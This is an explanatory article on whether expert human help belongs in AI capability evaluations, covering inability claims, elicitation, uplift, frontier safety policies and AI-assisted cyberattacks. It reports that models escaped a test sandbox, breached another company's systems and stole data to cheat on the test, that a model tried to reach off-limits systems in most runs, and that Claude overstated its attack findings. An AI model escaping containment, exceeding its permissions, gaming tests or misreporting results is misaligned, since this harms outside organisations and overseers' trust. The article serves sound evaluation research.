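# Human-Assisted AI Agents in Capability Evaluations: Whether Expert Help Belongs in the Test

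## What a human-assisted capability test is and why it is disputed

A human-assisted capability test measures what an AI model can do when an expert may correct its mistakes, suggest next steps or clear obstacles. It is one kind of dangerous-capability evaluation, which AI developers and government institutes use to check whether a model could help someone do things like break into a power company's network or make a biological weapon. In most of these evaluations, the model works alone. Evaluators disagree about whether expert help belongs in the test. The answer matters most when a developer wants to justify releasing a model by arguing that it lacks the dangerous capability.

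### A task, a harness, a budget and a score

Evaluators cannot safely test whether a model helps with bioweapons by having someone make one, so they use proxy tasks, which are safe exercises on which success correlates with the dangerous skill. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives simple examples, such as correctly answering more than half of a set of questions about bioweapon development, or spotting weaknesses in a login system from a list of facts about it. In cybersecurity the usual exercise is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the solver has to get into a system and find a "flag", normally a random string. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) notes that a program can mark the result, because the solver either has the string or does not. Some newer tests have no planted weaknesses. FrontierCyber, the main suite in Irregular's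 *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model an objective against current off-the-shelf software and hardware and leaves it to find its own way in.

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, which is software that holds its prompts, tools and memory and runs a loop, passing each of the model's commands to a computer and feeding the result back to the model. The model and harness together are called an agent.

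Evaluators then cap how long the agent may run. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists caps on steps, time, spending and tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). The caps keep tests affordable and comparable, and for a long time they did little harm, because agents soon went off track and a larger budget barely helped. That began to change in November 2025 for the strongest models on cyber tasks. Working with Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, AISI found that recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger. AISI's *More compute, more capability* adds that a single score doesn't show the cap used, and that raising the cap changes how hard a task the agent can solve.

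The score is usually a pass rate. On FrontierCyber, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, AISI's researchers report Pass@k, the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in k tries. They warn that such a figure shows the outcome but not how the agent reached it.

An autonomous run is a test in which no person intervenes between the starting instruction and the end. AISI gave an example in December 2026 with Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated computer network on which testers can stage a whole attack, from first entry to final goal). According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2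 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, puts GPT-6.2 Astra's count at 12 out of 12. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do but not how the public versions would behave.

Capability elicitation is evaluators' term for getting a model to show the most it can do. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* gives examples of techniques, including better prompts, tools such as a command line or internet access, picking the best of several answers, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. AISI cites research that found the gain comparable to that from 5 to 20 times more training compute. None of its examples involves a person helping during the run.

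### What an inability claim has to establish

Capability elicitation matters because developers use a model's failure on a test to claim that it lacks a stated dangerous capability. They make this inability claim to justify releasing the model or using lighter safeguards. The claim usually forms part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable, which engineers in nuclear power, aviation and railways already write. Clymer and colleagues compared the arguments for AI safety to reasons a diamond might be safe from a robber. In the inability argument, the diamond is safe because the robber is an infant. In the other arguments, it is safe because the robber is in jail, because the robber does not steal, or because the head of the security firm vouches for it.

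Reduced to its frame, an inability claim has four parts:

1. The model failed the test.
2. The test was at least as easy as the real harm, so a model that fails the one would fail at the other.
3. The elicitation was good enough to bring out what the model has.
4. A safety margin covers whatever the evaluators missed.

Clymer and colleagues also require that the model stay incapable for as long as it is in use, even if people modify it, and that the red team (the testers who play the attacker) be "sufficiently competitive" with real users at finding ways to cause harm. Goemans and colleagues tie the claim to a threat actor, the person or group who might misuse the model. In their worked example, the developer must show that the model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure.

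Human help most directly affects the quality of the elicitation. Goemans and colleagues require more elicitation effort for more sophisticated threat actors. A modest attempt may be enough for an unsophisticated attacker, but a sophisticated one calls for the best known prompts, tools, harnesses and fine-tuning (extra training on examples of the task). They also mention briefly that an agent in an automated test may work on its own or "with some hinting or oversight by an evaluator". Help also affects how the test compares with the real harm. A real attacker who gets stuck can ask a colleague, so a test that doesn't allow this is harder than the real attack in that respect, even if its task is much simpler.

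Clymer and colleagues propose to measure the safety margin with component tasks and easier versions of the dangerous task. If a model manages only an easy version, the margin is the difference in difficulty between that version and a real attack that the model carries out by itself. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the pass mark conservatively, so that a later improvement in harnesses does not immediately make the model dangerous. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must judge risks against defined tiers with built-in safety margins, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A safety margin is hard to size because it must exceed what better elicitation would add, which the developer has not measured.

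In 2024, Goemans and colleagues wrote that developers largely relied on inability arguments, explicit or implicit. Confidence in these arguments has since fallen. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out" a given harmful capability. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) went further, arguing that observing a model's behaviour from outside cannot, on its own, give the assurance that a high-stakes release needs. That review concerned scheming, in which a model may hide what it can do, which is less of a concern when the danger is a human attacker who wants the model to perform well. Still, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) revised the same DeepMind case to rest mainly on control measures, and noted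 that many objections would be "fatal for an inability argument alone".

### A ten-step task that stops at step 4

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that completing a task shows a model can do at least that much, but failing it does not establish an upper limit on the model's ability.

An invented example, which later sections also use, shows why. In a ten-step task on a cyber range, an agent has to get from an ordinary employee's computer to a file on a protected server. Evaluators treat each step as a milestone for scoring progress. In steps 1 to 3, the agent maps the network, finds a neglected machine and collects a password there. In step 4, it has to use that password to log in to a second machine. The login program pauses until someone types "yes", but the agent's command tool does not display the question,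 so the agent concludes that the password is wrong. It looks for other passwords until its budget runs out, and fails the task with three of the ten milestones passed. A competent helper would have seen the problem within a minute and written one line saying that the password works and the program is waiting for an answer.

In a second version of this example, the program is not waiting for anything. The second machine is well defended, and step 4 requires finding a flaw that the agent would have to discover on its own. The agent again searches for passwords until its budget runs out and scores three out of ten. In both versions, the evaluators learn nothing about steps 5 to 10 because the agent never reaches them.

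Agents with very different abilities can get such a score. If the steps are independent, one agent might have a 90% chance at every step except step 4, where the invisible question cuts its chance to 2%. Its chance of finishing alone is 0.9⁹ × 0.02, or about 0.8%, so ten runs would show no success more than nine times in ten. If a helper clears step 4, the chance of finishing rises to 0.9⁹, about 39%. A weaker agent might have the same 90% chance at steps 1 to 3 but only 2% at every step from step 4 on. Alone, it also gets stuck at step 4, but the same help usually takes it no further than step 5.

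Real tests have produced swings of this kind, though from a software change rather than a human helper. Barnett and Thiergart cite a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old, exploited only 5% of a common type of memory flaw. With a new harness, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several tries. An inability claim based on the 5% result would have been badly wrong, mainly because of the harness.

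### What counts as help

A human-assisted run is a test run in which a person may steer, correct or unblock the agent while it works. An intervention is one act of such help, which may be a hint, a correction, or a choice among steps the agent has proposed. The benchmark *ProSoftArena* (2026), which tests agents in professional software, allows two kinds of help. A human expert may watch the agent, take over to fix a serious error, and hand back control. The agent may also ask for help by calling a special tool and stating what it needs and why. The difference matters in the ten-step example, where the agent believes the password is wrong. If it asked for help, it would ask for another password, so only a person watching would notice the real obstacle.

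A run counts as assisted if the agent gets human help after the run starts. Engineers put a great deal of skill into the prompts and tools of an autonomous run, but they do so beforehand. If the evaluators had written "some login programs wait for an answer" into the starting instructions, the agent would have had much the same information, but the run would have counted as autonomous.

Readers may easily confuse assisted runs with uplift trials, which measure uplift, or how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. An uplift trial randomly assigns people to work with or without the model and compares their results. The control group typically gets basic internet access but no AI, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. For the ten-step task, an uplift trial might recruit a hundred novices, give half of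 them the model and count how many in each half reach the file. An assisted run scores the agent, which does most of the work itself, rather than the people, and it need not have a control group.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists other uses of the word "uplift." Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, apply it to any gain in human performance from access to AI. AISI associates it with harmful tasks and bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for the difference between one model version and the next. Readers who see "no significant uplift" in a safety report should check which meaning the writers intended.

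### The dispute

Supporters of including people in the test argue that real attackers are people with tools, who notice when an agent is stuck and get it moving again, so a test without such people understates the danger. Barnett and Thiergart write that tests for misuse work only if the evaluators are better than the attackers at finding what a model can do, which supports this view. They think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but may fall short of a nation state.

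Opponents of human help argue that the score of an assisted run reflects the helper's ability as well as the model's, and that a strong enough expert could get a weak agent through all ten steps. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites a related concern, that testers' expertise is hard to standardise, which makes results hard to compare between studies.

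The objection is stronger against a success than against a failure. If the agent reaches the file with an expert's help, someone has to work out whether the agent or the expert was responsible. If the agent fails even with help from a competent expert who did not mislead it, the developer has better evidence of inability than if the agent had failed on its own.

The question is moot for Zero Energy, because two models no longer need human help there. It remains open for harder tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved none of the FrontierCyber challenges in Elite, the top difficulty class, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The pass rate doesn't show whether a skilled person working with the agent would have changed these results.

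## Deciding whether the claim covers the model alone or the model with people

"This model cannot break into a company's network" can mean that the model would fail by itself, that professional hackers gain nothing from using it, or that a beginner who uses it would still fail. A model can be safe in one of these senses and dangerous in another. Each claim needs a different test, so evaluators have to choose which one to test before they decide whether anyone may help the agent.

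### Three claims and three threats

The claim that a model cannot do X by itself addresses the threat of a model acting on its own. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed such a case, in which models taking an internal cyber test escaped their isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the models exploited a previously unknown flaw and took information that helped them cheat on the test. To show that a model could not do this, evaluators need autonomous runs with a strong harness, a large budget, and enough repeats to catch a rare success. An expert who volunteers hints would spoil the test, because a model acting on its own would not have that help.

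An agent might find someone to help it, though. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards, defines "long-range autonomy" to include tricking people when the task requires it. So an autonomy test is still valid if a tester plays a gullible employee and does what the agent asks, because the agent had to obtain that help itself.

The claim that no expert team can do X with the model that it could not do before is about skilled groups, such as a state's hacking unit or a laboratory with trained virologists. To test it, evaluators need to know what experts achieve with and without the model. In a CSIS example of what experts can add, researchers used AI models trained on genomes to design thousands of candidate viruses that kill bacteria, made and tested nearly 300 of them, and got 16 that worked. They also needed specially tuned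 models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening. Their success is evidence of what experts can do with AI, but very weak evidence of what a beginner could do with the same models.

If the claim is that no novice can do X with the model, the best evidence comes from watching novices try. An expert tester would notice mistakes that a novice would miss, making the model look more dangerous in a novice's hands than it is. Evaluators have to define X as carefully as they define who is attempting it. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on completing the multi-stage work. A developer could truthfully claim that novices got no significant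 help with the lab work, but not that they got no help writing the protocol.

### The claims as formulas

Let *m* be the model, *h* a harness, *p* a person or team, and *H* a class of people, such as novices or professional hackers. *S(m, h)* is the chance that model *m* in harness *h* completes task X in an autonomous run. *S(m, h, p)* is the chance when *p* works with the model, and *S(p)* is the chance when *p* works without the model. The limits on time and money are the same throughout. "Max" means the highest value among the available choices.

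- Alone(*m*) = max over *h* of *S(m, h)*
- Team(*m*, *H*) = max over *h*, and over *p* in *H*, of *S(m, h, p)*
- Gain(*m*, *H*) = Team(*m*, *H*) − max over *p* in *H* of *S(p)*

The Alone score is the model's best score over all harnesses. The Team score is the best score over all harnesses and all the people in the class. Gain is the Team score minus what the same class achieves without the model.

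If *c* is the highest score that the developer considers safe, the three inability claims are:

- the model cannot do X by itself: Alone(*m*) < *c*
- it gives experts nothing important: Gain(*m*, experts) < *c*
- no novice can do X with it: Team(*m*, novices) < *c*

Subtracting the score people would get without the model barely changes the result for novices, who would score close to zero, but changes it a great deal for experts, who may already succeed often.

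A model's failure on one test sets no upper limit on Alone, and OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as only a lower bound. Similarly, a low average across people sets no upper limit on Team. If a hundred novices average 3%, one of them may still succeed half the time, and the formula for Team uses that novice's rate. Team also depends on who counts as a novice. OpenAI includes "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", which covers many people, some of them quite good.

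A novice cannot build a good harness but can often download one that an expert built, so evaluators shouldn't limit novices to harnesses they could write themselves. If the people in a class can get the best harness, Team is never lower than Alone, because a person can always start the agent and leave it to work. A model that fails with the best helpers in a class therefore also fails alone, but a model that fails alone may succeed with help.

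### One model can pass one claim and fail another

The ten-step task from the previous section shows how much the claims can differ. Suppose step 4 now has two obstacles: a hidden flaw that only a skilled person would find, and the question that the agent's command tool doesn't display, which anyone watching the screen could answer. Experts without a model reach the file 30% of the time, and the developer treats a success rate under 20% (or a gain under 20 percentage points) as safe.

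Model A has a 98% chance at each of nine steps but only 2% at step 4, because it cannot find the flaw. Model B has a 90% chance at each of those nine steps and 2% at step 4, because it finds the flaw but never sees the question. Model C has a 90% chance at every step. A helper who can clear step 4 does so and gives no other help.

| Model | Alone | With novices | With experts | Gain to experts | Inability claims that hold |
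|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.7% | 1.7% | 83% | 53 points | alone, novices |
| B | 0.8% | 39% | 39% | 9 points | alone, experts |
| C | 35% | 35% | 39% | 9 points | experts |

A would raise a professional group's success rate from 30% to 83%, and B would let a beginner succeed nearly 40% of the time, but autonomous runs alone would make the two look about equally harmless. A developer could truthfully report that C gives experts no important gain, even though C alone now does better than the experts do without it.

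These numbers are invented, and real experts would do more than clear one step, so the expert figures for B and C are probably too low. But the same pattern would appear with other values whenever one group of people can fix the model's weak point and another cannot.

### What the companies and the EU have written

OpenAI uses all three kinds of claim, and writes that its thresholds describe things a model might "help someone do" or "do on its own". Its framework has two levels, High and Critical. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the full cycle of engineering or making a biological threat "without human intervention". For research on AI itself, a model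 reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, which is a claim about OpenAI's own staff working with the model.

In cybersecurity, a model with tools reaches the Critical level if it can either find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, "given only a high level desired goal". Both conditions describe the model alone. If the task were hard enough to count, Model A would fall short of this level, however much it helped a professional group.

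Such a model would have to be covered by the High level, where the wording is less clear. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, "including by automating" whole operations or the discovery and use of flaws. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that AI might enormously strengthen human hackers before it automates anything. The word "including" leaves room to count such a model, but the definition doesn't require OpenAI to do so.

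In August 2026 OpenAI reported that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at High rather than Critical. The next month, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first model to reach Critical. It repeated both conditions and explained them as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws "without a person guiding each step". This differs slightly from "without human intervention", because an expert who corrects the agent at two steps out of forty has intervened without guiding each step.

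The evidence has the same ambiguity. OpenAI describes "expert-led assessments" in which Astra broke out of a hardened browser's protections and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account. It doesn't report whether the experts only set the targets and checked the results, or also steered the agent. This did little harm in Astra's case, because any error by OpenAI would have been towards stronger safeguards than necessary. It would matter more for a model that fell short, because failing with expert steering is stronger evidence of inability than failing without it.

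These definitions may change. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a new version of the Preparedness Framework was on the way. A few months earlier, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published to meet Californian and European rules, had said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of the company's approach.

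Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) focuses more on models assisting people. Its critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concerns uplift to "low to medium resourced actors". A model reaches the critical level for cyber attacks by giving enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale, but Google doesn't specify who receives that uplift. A footnote defines the baseline for both levels as a world without generative AI. For cyber attacks, an evaluator still has to choose whose baseline to use. The same evidence might show a large gain for a small criminal gang and none for a state.

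Google treats AI research differently. A model reaches the automation level when it can fully do the work of any Google team that is improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. The acceleration level requires only that AI has already made progress substantially faster than its historical rate, and Google expects such a speed-up to come from models built into people's workflows rather than from the model alone. Google doesn't expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so it may use its own progress as evidence, which partly avoids the problem of finding representative testers. Evaluators of cyber misuse can't do this because the most determined users are people they don't know.

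Google also has a lower level for stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and work out its own circumstances. A model reaches it when Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Ordinarily a weak test favours the developer, because a model that fails it looks safe. This wording reverses the burden of proof, so if a test is too weak to rule out the danger, the model ought to count as having reached the level.

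Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has also mixed the types of claim. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists version 2.2, from 2025, in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. That version's levels for chemical and biological weapons were based on the help a model could give people, from those with basic technical training to state programmes that already have experts. The first level for AI research was fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher.

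Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI are to match the elicitation that the relevant misuse actors could realistically achieve. METR (2025), in a sample framework built around the code, lists state-of-the-art elicitation among the requirements for testing. If the actor is an expert group, matching its abilities would seem to include steering the agent, since experts can do that. But a company could also take "elicitation" to mean prompts, tools and fine-tuning, and leave people out.

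OpenAI has a similar gap. It intends its tests to approximate what the adversary in its threat model could extract from the model. The measures it lists for this are the best system settings, a version that rarely refuses, the best available harnesses and, if outsiders will get the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), fine-tuning. All of these concern the software. Human experts come in later, in the "deep dives" that OpenAI may order to check its automated tests. They red-team and consult there, but OpenAI doesn't state whether they may steer the model.

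### Arguments for each kind of claim

Claims about the model alone are easier to check. Another laboratory with the same model, harness and budget can repeat the runs, and no helper contributes to the result. These claims are also cheap enough to test often. OpenAI runs its automated evaluations before every release that the framework covers, and argues that faster releases make such scalable tests more necessary. A company that updates its models every few weeks could hardly reassemble the same team of experts each time.

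Claims about the model alone also suit loss of control, where there may be no person with bad intentions. OpenAI accepts "Lack of Autonomous Capability" as one argument that a misaligned model would be safe. Astra's developers could no longer use that argument in cybersecurity, so they relied on monitoring and evidence about the model's behaviour instead. In tests based on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to get into off-limits systems in 56% of runs, and that Astra never did.

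Most misuse has a person behind it. Anyone who claims that a model is safe from misuse because it fails alone is assuming that this person contributes nothing after starting it. That assumption is strange for a professional hacker. It is more reasonable for a novice, but the case of model B shows that even a novice can sometimes supply what the model lacks.

For claims about teams, evaluators must also choose a baseline, and the choice can change the result. Suppose experts reach the file 30% of the time without AI, and four successive models raise this to 45%, 60%, 75% and 90%. Each model adds 15 points over its predecessor, which is under the 20-point limit, but the second model already adds 30 points over no AI. OpenAI and Google both guard against this by fixing the baseline. OpenAI's biological level uses the tools of 2021, and Google's uses a world without generative AI.

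Some of the drift can return when developers choose safeguards. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection, though it must announce the change and stay more protective than the other company. Google also considers what other public models can do when it judges the remaining risk. This is sensible for a single release, but if every developer reasons this way, the total danger can grow while each company adds only a little.

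A claim about a model working with people also needs to specify which people. CSIS compares an attacker's resources to a ladder made of expertise, money, materials and access, which has to reach the point where a given harm becomes possible for that attacker. Each attacker already has some of the rungs, and AI adds others. The same model can bring a well-equipped laboratory up to that point and leave a novice far below it, because the novice still has no lab. The clearest case is nuclear weapons, where a model that helps design uranium enrichment equipment gives almost nothing to someone without uranium, but may save real time for a state that already has reactors and scientists.

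CSIS recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can accomplish with and without the model, which gives evaluators four gains to measure. This would be expensive, and few evaluators could get a state to take part. They can narrow the comparisons somewhat before testing begins. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that advises companies on these frameworks, suggests that companies write detailed scenarios specifying the threat actor and the stages of an attack, and look for the bottlenecks where AI would help most. If the bottleneck is finding new flaws, novices are probably the wrong people to test first.

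One model may need more than one claim. OpenAI set out separate safeguards for Astra against malicious users and against the model's own unauthorised actions. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate chapters on misuse and on loss of control. An evaluator with a budget for only one set of sessions could get some evidence for both claims by reporting the human interventions that remain, which is another item on CSIS's list. If an agent reaches the file with two expert corrections, both at step 4, the result shows what a skilled group could do with the agent today and what the agent would have to learn to do the same thing alone.

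## Deciding whether a harness must include experts

A developer that claims its model would not let a certain group of people do X has to test what that group could do with the model. Its evaluators can build the best harness they know and let the agent run alone, or they can also have skilled people help the agent while it works, which in effect makes those people part of the harness. The argument for requiring live help starts from human-bounding elicitation, in which a red team stands in for real attackers because evaluators cannot give the attackers the model and watch. The test is adequate if the team can get at least as much out of the model as the attackers could, because the team's best result is then an upper bound on what the attackers could achieve.

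The argument for including human help in evaluations goes back to the time of GPT-4, when a forum commenter objected to a report in which AI agents had failed a set of tasks. The commenter asked ordinary ChatGPT to do one of the tasks, counting the dogs in an image on a server, and got a reasonable answer after passing back only the error messages. The commenter thought the important question was whether any agent could ever do the task, given a reasonable number of tries and some assistance, and that combinations of model and human should also be tested. This was one informal attempt, possibly with a newer version of the model. A harness can also pass back error messages without a person, so the agents' failure may have come from the harness.

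### Matching the attacker's labour and skill

Suppose a developer is worried about terrorists who work alone, and it hires 100 full-time contractors to try to misuse its model in a safe setting. The contractors probably outnumber all such terrorists, and each is probably more skilled than any of them. If the contractors fail to misuse the model, the terrorists should fail too.

Evaluators have to count hours as well as people. If the contractors have four weeks before release, they can put in 16,000 hours. Sixty lone attackers who each spend ten hours a week for a year put in about 31,000 hours in total, but they don't pool their work, so each has only 520. The developer still has the advantage unless success is partly luck. If each attacker has a 2% chance, the chance that at least one of the sixty succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%. To see a success that rare, the contractors would have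 to make many separate attempts as well as work together.

The comparison also assumes that the contractors are allowed to use their skill. If the rules let them write prompts and tools but forbid them to touch the agent once it has started, only the expertise they built into the harness can help. In the ten-step task, a lone attacker could type "yes" when the login program waits for an answer, but under these rules the 100 contractors could not.

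A state's hacking unit may have as many people as the red team, more experience of real break-ins, and years to work. In that case, the red team's failure doesn't show the most that the unit could achieve, and the developer has to add a safety margin or drop the claim for that attacker.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the people who might improve it include the whole machine-learning research community, and no red team can stand in for all of them. This may not matter much on the day of the test, because the contractors can read the same published methods as a lone attacker. But methods keep improving after release, and a developer cannot recall weights it has published. If it had kept them on its own servers, it could rerun the test and tighten its safeguards as methods improved.

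Attackers' methods can spread within a year. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored group's method for running largely automated attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026 every class of attacker the company investigated was using this method, and that public frameworks reproduced much of the group's software. A red team without such a framework that matched lone criminals in October 2025 would have fallen behind them by the following summer.

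### The argument for requiring live help

The argument for a requirement has four premises:

- Attackers help their agents during an attack.
- Their help gets an agent further than it would get alone.
- A test of misuse must give the model at least what the attacker would give it.
- Nothing cheaper, such as a larger computing budget, can replace that help.

If all four are true, a test without expert help understates what skilled attackers can do with the model.

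Few people dispute that a test should match the attacker, and the EU's code of practice requires it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives the code's examples of suitable measures, which do not include human help: computing power at test time, rate limits, scaffolding (another word for a harness), tools, fine-tuning and prompts.

Companies have been vague about the attacker resources their tests are meant to match. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' safety policies, quotes one developer's rule that elicitation resources should be extrapolated to those available to the actors in its threat models. The paper gave the developer 75% on this criterion and asked for more detail about what resources the developer assumed the actors had. Nobody can check whether a developer's test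 matches the attackers in its threat models until the developer states whether those attackers can steer an agent.

Whether help gets an agent further depends on where the agent is stuck, as the ten-step example shows. Safety tests provide little direct evidence because most give people a job other than helping the agent. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) describes evaluations in which people rate a model's outputs for harm or accuracy, and argues that these miss how someone might modify or use the outputs. A competition study from William & Mary, an American university, addresses the open question of whether experts still improve on the strongest agents.

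### What people do in real attacks

The best-documented case is the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, when a Chinese state-sponsored group used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that the operators contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. In an announcement with the same title, Anthropic put the number of critical human decisions at "perhaps 4-6" per campaign.

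The full report also gives times for two stages. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and building an attack on it, and an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work and approving the attack. In a later stage, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, with five to twenty minutes of human review. The operators therefore supplied about 1% to 14% of the time in these stages.

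Most of the operators' decisions were approvals of the move from scouting to attacking, the use of stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and the choice of data to take. In a practice network, where the answer is always yes, a helper who only gave such approvals would hardly change the agent's score. But the operators also had to check Claude's results, because it overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work. Checking would change a score, because if the agent in the ten-step task brought a false password to step 4, a person who tested it first could keep the agent from wasting the rest of its budget.

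Anthropic based its estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of requests to Claude. It couldn't see any hours the operators spent with other tools, so the human share may have been larger. The operators may also have contributed much more to the result than their tenth of the effort suggests.

Human involvement in other attacks in 2025 and 2026 ranged from constant direction to none. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a 2026 CSIS commentary, described fully autonomous attacks as "largely aspirational" and human operators as central. In September 2026, Google had still not seen an attack run from start to finish without human direction, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*. In November, the Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first one in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). The system behind it compares widely used software before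 and after a security patch, infers the flaw that was fixed, and writes and launches an attack on it, according to Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026).

| Attack | What the AI did | What people did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine Mexican government agencies | Searched hundreds of servers and sped up work on exploits | One operator directed every stage | CSIS |
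| Espionage consistent with Russian state activity, more than 20 organisations | Ran phishing and rebuilt malware that security products had detected | Made each targeting decision and refined the agents' instructions | Anthropic |
| Chinese state-sponsored espionage, about 30 organisations | 80–90% of the tactical work | Four to six critical decisions per campaign | Anthropic |
| French-speaking hacktivist, 42 targets, at least 14 breached | Sub-agents looked for weaknesses and vetted findings from different models | One person ran the campaign | Anthropic |
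| French media, entertainment and education websites | Worked out flaws from patches, then wrote and launched the attacks | Nothing during the attack | Otto |

So only some attackers help their agents, probably in good part because their targets differ. A system that attacks recently patched software across many websites can move on when an attempt fails, so helping one stuck agent is rarely worth a person's time. A spy who wants a particular ministry's files has more reason to help, because no other target will do. Anthropic found that people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them, and that several of the most serious compromises came from operations in which a person directed every step.

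The helpers in these cases were not always experts. Some affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, gave the AI a general goal and left the details to it, often without understanding the network they were in. One affiliate went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The security company Acronis, in *BOSSAI*, described one operator who used 12 agents against organisations in 11 countries, which is too many for one person to watch closely.

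*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives reason to doubt that the attacker's skill matters most. The study gave risk scores to 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned over a year for malicious cyber activity. An account's technical skill correlated only weakly, at 0.28, with the rest of its score. The 2025 espionage group got the maximum score of 100, though dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many attack techniques. The researchers attributed the difference to the software the group had built around the model. That is an argument for spending an evaluation budget on the harness before helpers. But the score measures intent, the model's contribution and impact, and Claude rated skill from the accounts' prompts and tool use, so the study cannot show how often a skilled operator rescued a stuck agent.

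Only 54 of the 832 accounts used a model to move from machine to machine inside a network, the stage where the ten-step agent gets stuck. The others either never got that far or did that part without the model. For those attackers, an evaluator would learn more from watching people work with the model on single stages than from any run where the agent does nearly everything.

### Objections and replies

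Opponents of a requirement argue that a good enough expert can make any model succeed, so an assisted test can never show inability. An unassisted test cannot prove inability either, but the objection is correct for raw scores. In the previous section's example, experts reach the file 30% of the time without a model. They would still succeed about 30% of the time with a useless one, so no model could count as safe under a 20% limit. Evaluators can avoid this by subtracting the experts' success rate without a model, which requires more sessions, or by choosing tasks that the experts cannot finish alone in the time allowed. They can also let the experts advise the agent but not type commands.

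A related objection is that the result depends on who the helper is. Irregular designs its cyber tests so that the outcome of a run does not depend on human or expert judgement. A run succeeds when the flag appears in the agent's commands or output. Evaluators can keep this scoring rule in an assisted run, but the help itself would vary. One helper sees at once that the login program is waiting for an answer, and another looks for a better password, so the same agent scores 39% with the first and about 1% with the second.

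Evaluators can reduce this problem by using several helpers. If one competent helper in three would notice the waiting program, a test with a single helper has a 33% chance of finding the agent's real ability. With three helpers who work separately, the chance is 70%, and with six it is 91%. Some of the variation between helpers is also informative, because attackers differ too and the highest score matters more than the average.

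Publishing a full record of what the helpers did would let others check the result, but it could also show attackers how to get more out of the model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities may be sensitive to share, so evaluators may have to show the record to a government institute or an auditor and publish only the counts.

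Experts are also scarce, and outside testers may get only a short time with a model before release. *ProofAgent Harness* (2026) similarly argues that human review of agents' runs becomes expensive, slow and inconsistent when people must review every transcript and every version. It proposes having experts set up the test beforehand and then running it automatically. That keeps costs down, but the experts can only prepare for obstacles they foresee.

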